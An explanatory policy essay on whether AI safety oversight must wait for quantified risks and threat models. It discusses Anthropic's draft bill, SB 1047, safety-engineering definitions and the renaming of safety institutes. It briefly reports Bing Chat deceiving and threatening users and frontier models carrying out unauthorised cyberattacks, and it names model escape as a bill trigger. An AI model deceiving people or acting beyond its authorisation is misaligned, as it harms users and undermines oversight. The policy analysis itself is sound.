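# Must AI safety oversight wait for quantified risks and threat models?

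## What is the dispute about?

AI safety oversight is when governments place legal duties on companies that develop AI to try to prevent serious accidents and misuse. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about how much a government must know about a danger before it imposes such duties. Some want a measured probability of harm first, or at least a detailed account of how the harm would happen. Others answer that a government that waits for either may act too late, and that companies hold some of the missing knowledge and won't share it until a law requires them to.

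For example, by early November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had shared its own draft federal bill with members of the US Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill's main provisions would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The department could also ask a federal judge to halt a model if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or do damage worth over $1 billion. Baker Botts adds that no damage on that scale has yet occurred, judging by the incident reports that leading laboratories have recently disclosed.

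A legislator might reasonably ask how likely such an event is in the next twelve months. Experts have no agreed figure, and there is no series of past events from which to estimate one. The draft would require every covered developer to test its models and report on them, whether or not anyone had found a danger in them. It would allow a model to be halted only if a danger was foreseeable and near, but would not require a numerical probability. The dispute is about whether the lack of a figure is a good reason to vote against either part.

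### The vocabulary, with a dam as the example

Much of the disagreement depends on words that people use loosely. An example with invented figures, an imaginary dam above a village, helps to distinguish them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For example, holding a lake behind a dam above people's houses is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how sound the dam is and how many people live below it, so the same dam would pose far less risk above an empty moor.

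A quantified risk estimate gives the probability, or a range of probabilities, that a harm of stated severity will occur within a stated period. For the dam, the estimate might be that a breach that kills more than 50 people has between a 1 in 20,000 and a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in any one year. "The dam is 99 per cent safe" does not qualify because it doesn't specify a harm or a period.

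A threat model is a step-by-step account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, past which defences, and with what result. In one threat model for the dam, a week of rain fills the reservoir, a spillway gate jams, and the operator, alone on the night shift, cannot free it by hand. Water runs over the top of the earth bank and cuts it away, and the flood reaches the village before people warned by the siren can get uphill. Another threat model could begin with a saboteur, and the defences that matter would then be fences and guards.

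Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. A dam, for example, may make a village's ordinary floods rarer while adding a small chance of a much worse one. For AI, the baseline is usually search engines, textbooks and older software. The choice of baseline matters. Bengio and colleagues include existing AI models, so a new model that helps an attacker slightly more than the last one counts as adding very little risk, even if ten such steps together have added a lot.

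An evidential standard is the amount and kind of evidence that must exist before a government imposes a rule. A county might require every dam owner to file an inspection report without any sign of trouble at a particular dam, but require an engineer's finding of instability before it orders a reservoir drained. The kind of evidence also varies by field. Health officials usually expect trials or observational data, while economic policymakers routinely act on models and forecasts. Finally, an oversight regime is a set of legal duties on developers (registration, reporting, testing, audit, approval) and the body that enforces them. For dams, the equivalent is the county's dam-safety office and its rulebook.

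### Evidence, threat models and numbers

Someone who complains that a rule "lacks evidence" may want credible evidence that a danger exists, a developed threat model, or a numerical estimate of the risk. A government can meet one of these demands without being able to meet the next.

Evidence of a risk can be credible without a threat model. If a surveyor finds that the crest of a dam has sunk ten centimetres since the last visit, there is good reason for concern, even if nobody yet knows why it sank or how the dam would fail. Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023, was a similar case because it sometimes became deceptive or threatened its users. According to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Microsoft never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind this behaviour. They accept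 that Bing Chat could not directly harm anyone. Outsiders therefore had clear evidence that a released product could seriously misbehave, but no account of the cause or of how the same fault in a more capable system would injure somebody.

A threat model can likewise exist without a number. Suppose engineers trace the sinking to an old pipe buried in the bank and can describe each stage by which its collapse would bring the dam down. The chance of that happening next winter depends on the condition of a pipe that no one can inspect. The threat model for AI-assisted biological weapons has been in roughly this position. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The route is fairly clear, in that a person without training gets instructions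 and troubleshooting from a model, then must obtain materials and do the work. But it remains difficult to assess how far the material obstacles still stop such people, and nobody can estimate a reliable probability without knowing that.

The three do not always build on one another, because a number can also exist without a threat model. An insurer with records of thousands of similar dams can give a yearly failure rate without knowing how a particular dam would fail. There is no comparable record of mass-casualty events for AI, but there are personal estimates. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. His estimate doesn't specify the harm, the period or how the harm would happen, so it falls short of a quantified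 risk estimate. A legislator can learn from it what one well-placed person fears, but could not use it to decide which models need a safety audit.

Public objections to AI rules differ in the same way, although people tend to call them all "evidence-based policy". Casper and colleagues quote several. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and some of her colleagues opposed SB 1047, a state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, which is a complaint about credible evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to understand the marginal risks before they depart from existing rules, which would require a fairly detailed threat model and a comparison with older computer systems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash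 Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work) are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. They doubt that anyone can supply a better number, so they don't ask for one, and they argue against acting on speculative figures. A striking laboratory result might answer Lofgren's objection, partly satisfy Casado and make no difference to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about probabilities.

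### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

The wording has shifted a little since the first edition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The main text of the 2026 edition has "ineffective or even harmful" instead, and its summary adds the worry about entrenchment. These are more serious objections to acting early, because a harmful rule leaves people worse off and an entrenched one is hard to repeal, whereas an unnecessary one wastes effort. On the risk of waiting, the 2025 edition warned that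 a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible, while the corresponding passages in 2026 speak more generally of leaving society vulnerable. These changes don't support strong conclusions, since the 2026 glossary still has "ineffective or unnecessary" and neither edition recommends a policy.

A more useful change is in how the report explains the dilemma. The 2025 edition attributed it mainly to the pace and unpredictability of technical progress. The 2026 edition attributes it to gaps in scientific understanding and to information asymmetries between developers and outsiders. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. In the village example, the owner of the dam would hold the only gauges.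 If the village waited another year, the owner would gain a year of readings, but the villagers would learn almost nothing unless he chose to share them or someone required him to.

Disclosure alone would not close the scientific gaps. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, whose products often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A regulator who must prove a probability of harm before acting may therefore find that nobody has a method for doing so, and a developer who must prove safety with the same precision would face the same problem.

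A clean record is also less reassuring than it looks. Casper and colleagues note that many engineering disasters, including dam and bridge failures, followed long periods of normal operation, and that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. The argument has limits, because most dams that have stood for thirty years keep standing. Their record is evidence about common kinds of failure, but it is poor evidence about rare ones, which the Anthropic draft is meant to address.

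### Where people stand

Those who favor waiting say governments should rely on existing law until research has shown what AI adds to the dangers people already face. Advocates of precaution reply that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify delaying protection against serious harm. Casper and colleagues would start with duties, such as documentation and reporting, that are meant first to help people identify and study the risks. The most demanding view would require developers to show that a system is acceptably safe before they release it. They could do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

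These views overlap more than their slogans make it seem. Negligence, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies, so waiting for new rules does not leave them outside the law, although lawyers dispute how well those laws fit. Someone may also support reporting duties now and a requirement to prove safety later, for more capable models. They could write that change into an if-then rule, which is agreed in advance and imposes duties only when specified evidence appears.

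### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The 2026 edition of the safety report drew on evidence published before December 2025. AP reports that frontier models have since carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits. The November midterms gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

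Voters plainly cared about AI, but it is less clear what they wanted done about it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The poll is a weak guide to opinion on safety testing, because the question combined AI with data centres and voters on the same ballots approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. In Congress, members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a framework for managing risk. Some bills go further, including one introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. It would have the National Security Agency review covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory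 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

None of these proposals is certain to pass. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. But the Anthropic draft would override some state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would also override some state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models. If either draft became law, Congress's standard of evidence would replace some of the standards set by the states.

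## What does calling a rule a safety rule claim?

When people hear "safety rule", they tend to think of seat belts and smoke alarms, which protect against dangers everyone accepts are real. Some critics of AI safety bills think the name implies that the dangers these bills address are just as well established, when nobody has demonstrated them. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what "safety" means, and engineers, AI researchers and governments use the word differently.

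### The engineering meaning

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives engineers who write product standards a shared definition of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. By this definition, a ladder can be safe even though someone will eventually fall off a similar one.

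To call a dam safe in this sense, an engineer must first name a hazard, such as water running over the top. She must also say where and how the dam operates, because an overflow that would drown people in one valley might only ruin a hayfield in another. And someone must have set a risk threshold, the level of risk above which the owner has to act. Not all safety specialists accept this last step. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), for example, takes the goal to be eliminating losses in every state that the analysts foresee, rather than keeping the probability of loss below a tolerable level.

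Under the guide's procedure, the designer identifies the likely users, the intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. She then looks for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, estimates the risk from each, and reduces it until it is tolerable. The definition doesn't require a numerical threshold. The guide lets people decide what is tolerable by considering what is achievable, what it costs and what society accepts, and it tells them to review the answer as technology and knowledge improve.

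The ISO/IEC guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and it advises against using "safety" as an adjective where it adds no information. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". By the same reasoning, a bill that makes AI developers report accidents would be called an incident-reporting bill rather than a safety bill.

### Integrity levels and safety cases

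Some industries put numbers on the threshold. The four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) express how reliably a protective function must work when it is needed. According to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a function at SIL 3 has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent probability of failing when needed (its "probability of failure on demand"). It therefore reduces the risk by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000.

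Suppose that a flood large enough to overflow a dam comes once every ten years on average, and that an automatic gate is the only protection. If the county will tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years, the gate may fail in no more than one flood in 1,000, which is the weaker end of SIL 3. Engineers can do that calculation and test the gate, but the county has to set the figure of 10,000 years.

AI developers often report test scores that resemble safety integrity level (SIL) targets. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) questions whether standard tests connect such scores to what people find acceptable or to the probability of real harm. Refusing 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests in a test does not show that a model meets SIL 3. Someone who wants dangerous help can reword the request until the model answers, and no public body has said how many such answers would be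 too many.

Regulators often base their approval on a safety case, the developer's or owner's argument that a system is acceptably safe for its use and setting. The dam's owner might claim that the chance of an overflow in any year is less than 1 in 10,000. The owner would break that claim down into claims about rainfall, the gate and the night-shift operator, and support them with rain records, gate tests and drills. A reviewer would look for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. For example, the owner might have tested the gate only in summer, when ice couldn't jam it. If a builder later put up houses nearer the river, the owner would have to make the case again.

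*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds it unclear which hazardous events a safety case for a frontier model should cover, and questions a definition that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Those thresholds describe how severe the harm is. ISO/IEC defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, so a model that pursues the wrong goal would be a hazard even before it caused losses on that scale.

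### Safety without a threshold

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that AI developers and safety organisations have kept the engineers' vocabulary but dropped the thresholds. They call this "safety revisionism".

They begin by agreeing with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered quantitative risk analysis, that experts may estimate a risk but a democratic society should decide how much of it to tolerate. They say no legislature or international body has yet made that decision for AI.

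They then turn to the word "safety", which in the AI field has come to mean either alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend) or the control of dangerous capabilities. In their view, neither shows whether a system will hurt someone where people use it. They point to the Israeli military's use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. An aligned model could still mistranslate a call and help put a civilian on a target list.

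An engineer normally sets a threshold first and then uses a safety case to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead used a safety case to help set the target for how robust a model's safeguards should be. A developer that sets its target this way chooses the standard its own model must meet. They also criticise proposals for developers to argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the proposals neither define the catastrophe nor specify how small its probability must be.

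The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. In AI it usually means probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then uses to improve the safeguards. If testers find forty harmful answers and the developer fixes them all, the model is probably better, but nobody can say whether it is acceptably safe without specifying where it will be used and how much risk is acceptable.

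Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that developers are deciding for themselves how much risk the public must tolerate, including how many deaths. Every decision to release a model involves this judgement, and the developer makes it if no public body has. They add that familiar terms may lead officials to approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

Their evidence is mostly a comparison of definitions and company frameworks, with examples from military use. They don't document an official who approved a system after misunderstanding the term "safety case", so that danger remains a plausible prediction. Their point about the order of work doesn't depend on that prediction. They are less convincing on misuse, which they largely place outside the traditional subject of safety engineering. Under ISO/IEC's guide, drafters should consider foreseeable misuse. That guidance was probably written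 with careless consumers in mind rather than terrorists, but it is easily foreseeable that some people will ask a chatbot for things they shouldn't have.

### The wider meaning

Many AI researchers who use the word "safety" don't mean to claim what an engineer would. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, as well as work on terrorism and on systems that act against human interests.

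Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this meaning against two narrower ones. The first limits AI safety to preventing catastrophes from future systems, which pushes research on present harms to the margins. The second makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which would leave out conceptual work on alignment and proposals such as licensing models according to the computing power used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition best explains what recognised AI safety research has in common and which would do most to reduce harm, and they favour the broad one on both counts. They argue that the choice has practical effects because a field's boundaries influence who gets funding and whose advice reaches policymakers.

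Other writers define safety differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm, while *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, starts from the absence of harm but says that each sector needs its own thresholds for acceptable risk. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to treating safety as a property of a model, because harm usually comes from how technology, organisations and people interact. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, which led to a $14.5 billion flood control system even though weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. A law that requires tests only of AI models could likewise miss other causes of harm.

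Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, and researchers, like legislators, can aim to reduce harm without first agreeing how much harm is tolerable. A duty to report incidents is a safety rule in the broad sense if its purpose is to prevent harm, even if it turns out to prevent none. Calling a model safe because its developer obeyed the rule would be a much stronger claim. In the engineering sense, it would mean that somebody had compared the model's remaining risk with a threshold and found it tolerable. Supporters of Anthropic's draft bill can reasonably call its reporting duties safety rules, but they would have no basis for calling every model safe if its developer complied.

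### Does the word lend a rule authority it hasn't earned?

The objection to the word "safety" is that people defer to safety rules because they assume someone has found a real danger. A legislator who calls a bill a safety bill benefits from that deference. On this view, if nobody has demonstrated a hazard, the deference is unwarranted, and the legislator should either produce the evidence or defend the bill under a plainer name.

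The linguist Emily Bender goes further in *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024), arguing that talk of AI safety draws policymakers towards imaginary dangers and away from actual harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the large-scale theft of creative work. But a person could accept the objection without thinking that catastrophic risks are imaginary, because it requires only that nobody has shown them to be real.

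One reply is that lawmakers wrote safety laws long before they had risk figures. In 1893 the US Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which made railroads fit automatic couplers and power brakes. Khlaaf and Myers West date the first formal risk-analysis frameworks to the Cold War, so Congress could not have been applying a threshold from one. This is a good answer to the claim that a safety rule needs a quantified risk estimate, but a weaker answer to the objection above, because the hazard had already been demonstrated by railway workers losing fingers and lives between the cars. The reply therefore works better for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which have already happened, than for a mass-casualty biological attack with a model's help, of which there is no known case.

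Another reply is that measuring a risk cannot determine the threshold at which it becomes unacceptable. Suppose researchers established that a model added a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that would kill 50 people. A legislature would still have to decide whether the model's benefits justified that risk. It would also have to decide what the threshold covers. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, distinguishes the risk of one specific harm from the aggregated risk of a system, or several systems, over a longer period. A risk that seems tolerable for one model might not be tolerable for thirty models together. These are public choices that research cannot make, however long a government waits.

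A legislature can begin to make them by passing a law. Anthropic's draft, for instance, gives figures for the severity of the harm but not for its probability, so a judge would have to decide what probability is high enough. Even a complete threshold would be of limited use if nobody could tell whether a model exceeded it, so the reply doesn't remove the need for evidence about the risk itself.

The objection is a good reason for legislators to explain what they mean by "safety" and to avoid suggesting that a compliant model is harmless. But it is a weak argument for rejecting the rules, because renaming a safety bill the Frontier Model Reporting Act would not change the arguments for or against any duty in it.

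### The same gap, opposite conclusions

The lack of agreed thresholds can support less oversight or more. An opponent of new rules can argue that if nobody has said how much risk is too much, a government cannot show that developers have exceeded the limit and should leave them alone. Martin Casado's request that governments first understand marginal risks is compatible with this argument, although he asks for evidence about the risk rather than a threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that without a threshold, a developer cannot show that its system meets one, so nobody should rely on the system in weapons or critical infrastructure. They want existing military and safety-critical standards to stay in force while legislatures, courts and civil society work out thresholds for AI.

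The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof, but they are also often discussing different settings. Opponents of frontier AI bills are usually arguing about the release of general-purpose models, while Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with their use in defence, where demanding standards already exist. A person could consistently support letting companies release chatbots without a licence and forbidding an army to choose targets with those chatbots until they meet the army's usual standards.

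It is difficult to base a frontier AI law on Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. They hold that nobody can assess safety without a specific use or setting, but the main federal proposals would have developers or officials assess general-purpose models before anyone knows all the ways people will use them. Khlaaf and Myers West also accept that a society may need years or decades to settle its thresholds. Their argument gives a strong reason to keep an unproven model out of a missile battery, but much less guidance on what its developer should have to do before offering it to the public.

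Khlaaf and Myers West answer one popular case against safety rules. In February 2025 JD Vance, the US vice president, said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and called for building instead, starting with reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineering makes power plants reliable. They also think the AI field is partly to blame, because its loose use of "safety" made the word easier to dismiss as hand-wringing.

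### Why the safety institutes changed their names

Britain and the United States each had a government AI Safety Institute that tested advanced models. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name in 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, days after an AI summit in Paris. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

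In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) added that the new name would match what the public expected of such a body, and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He also wrote that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore these risks even though nobody yet knew their full extent. So although the minister had removed "safety" from the name, he still thought the government should study risks before anyone had measured them.

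The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, criticised the change. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the government institute might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned against superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security". She asked for safety-critical evaluation independent of the institute's partnerships with industry.

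The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Carvao (2025) saw the change as a move from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

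The department also said that CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" here seems to mean that an evaluator could test for the risk, not that it had already been proved. The list includes biosecurity, even though the strongest statement that several developers could make about biological weapons that year was that their tests hadn't ruled out meaningful help to novices. On this reading, the government would be testing for risks without waiting for someone else to prove them.

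Related bodies later dropped "Safety" from their names too. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "evolving priorities". About a year after CAISI's renaming, the US standards agency NIST removed the word from its AI consortium's name. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, a NIST official said the agency wanted to encourage innovation by expanding its work on measurement. The consortium's new task groups still cover risks and impacts, bias, and chemical and biological security.

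CAISI kept testing frontier models under its new name, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to it, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and appears to have more influence within its government. CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had been asked by November 2026 to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

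## What is the case for waiting for evidence?

The case for waiting took its present form in 2024, during the debate over a California bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to require developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against any they found. Opponents, including several members of Congress from his own party, argued that nobody had shown the dangers to be real. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

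### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive adaptations of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little supervision, if the act would be a crime for a human.

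Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as copied in AGORA's database of AI policy, a developer had to take several steps before training a model. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement on the nature and magnitude of the harms the model might cause.

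The bill set no probability above which a risk counted as unreasonable. It did require developers to provide much of the evidence that its critics said was missing. But it also banned the release of dangerous models, so a legislator who wanted the evidence but opposed the ban had to vote on both together.

The bill also contained a test of marginal risk, under which a harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. Wiener was therefore willing to have developers apply a marginal-risk test to each model under the law, while his critics wanted someone to demonstrate marginal risk before there was a law.

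### What Zoe Lofgren and her colleagues objected to

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also wrote that no standardised test yet let developers determine with confidence that their models could cause a critical harm, and she doubted that rules based on such tests would protect anyone.

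A well-documented attack would resolve her complaint about the danger but not the one about the tests, because a government can be sure of a danger and still lack a reliable way to check a particular model for it.

On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described the request as a rare step into state politics. Lofgren told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). A state assembly committee then amended the bill substantially. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the assembly's speaker that there was still no basis in evidence for "such a restrictive law", although they welcomed its whistleblower protections and new public reporting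 duties.

Lofgren and Eshoo preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs. They pointed out that if California discouraged its developers from releasing models openly, Californians could still download a model released in another state. This objection is about where a defence would work best, so it would stand even if researchers had proved the danger.

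Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, called the risks well documented. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons of mass destruction as a possible threat from their models, and that the biologist Kevin Esvelt expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Most of his evidence was expert expectations and company statements, which were a reason to take the danger seriously, but Lofgren could still say that the harm had not happened.

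Wiener had a better answer on testing. The largest developers had already promised the White House, and later a summit in Seoul, that they would carry out safety tests like those in the bill, so they could hardly call such tests impossible. He added that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. Replying to the eight members' letter in *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, also rejected waiting for "perfect information." But Lofgren hadn't asked for perfection, and telling a legislature that perfect evidence is too much to ask for doesn't help it much.

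The two sides also disagreed about how much the bill would burden developers. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noting that it had no licensing regime. People who think a rule is light will naturally ask for less evidence before they accept it, so some of the apparent disagreement about science was about the burden on developers.

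### What Newsom's veto message asked for

Newsom (2024) wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that he would not settle for one that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve.

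These demands are compatible. A trajectory analysis presumably means a study of where capabilities are heading, and researchers can make one before anybody is hurt. Newsom seems to have wanted a forecast backed by data rather than a count of people already harmed. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener called any suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Newsom didn't explain how good the forecast would have to be, so it is hard to say which of them was right.

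Some of Newsom's other objections would have justified a broader bill. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that a law covering only the expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted the rules to depend on whether people used a system in high-risk settings. To address these objections, legislators would have had to regulate more developers or more uses without any better evidence.

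The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom enlisted leaders in the AI field to help the state on the day of the veto. In 2025 the legislature took up a successor bill, SB 53. One difference from the vetoed bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, is that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model in their control but would not have to keep that ability.

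### The argument in premises

Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner, published a short defence of waiting less than three months after the veto. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in the outcome. The argument in Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, together with the points about cost that Lofgren made, comes to roughly this:

1. New rules for AI have costs, including lost innovation.
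2. Untested fears about AI have often been wrong.
3. Existing law already covers the known harms of computer systems.
4. So a government should add new rules only when research has shown what risk AI adds.

Most people would agree that regulation does some harm, but they disagree about how much. Lofgren predicted that SB 1047 would lead developers to stop releasing open models and perhaps to leave California. She cited Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe because of European rules. Wiener replied that opponents had predicted a similar exodus before California passed its data privacy law, and that it never came. Neither quantified the harm SB 1047 was likely to do. If lawmakers should discount speculative harms from AI, they should apply the same standard to the predicted harms of regulation.

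Casado supports his claim about false alarms with two examples. Many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, too dangerous to release, but much more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had feared deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful case in which they had.

These are reasonable examples of exaggerated fear, but two cases picked by a critic do not establish how often such fears are wrong, and GPT-2's harmlessness is poor evidence about far more capable models. Casado's description of the threat landscape is out of date, since AP has reported that frontier models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. He also calls AI "tremendously safe" because of self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Those are odd examples for an argument against new rules, because cars and medical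 devices have their own safety regulators.

The premise about existing law is stronger for some harms than for others. Someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud has still committed fraud. A coalition letter published by the trade group NetChoice (2024) made a related point, calling SB 1047 fundamentally flawed for regulating the development of models "instead of misuse". But punishing misuse works only if the offender can still be punished and the damage is bearable. It helps little if the harm is an epidemic, and a law against misuse does not require a developer to find out what its model can do.

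The conclusion depends heavily on what "marginal risk" means. Most writers count any added risk, but Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". That makes it almost true by definition that policy should shift only for marginal risks. His definition is also harder to meet. Suppose a model doubled the number of successful attacks on hospital computers by methods that criminals already use. That would add a lot of risk in the usual sense, but Casado could say that it had created no new class of risk.

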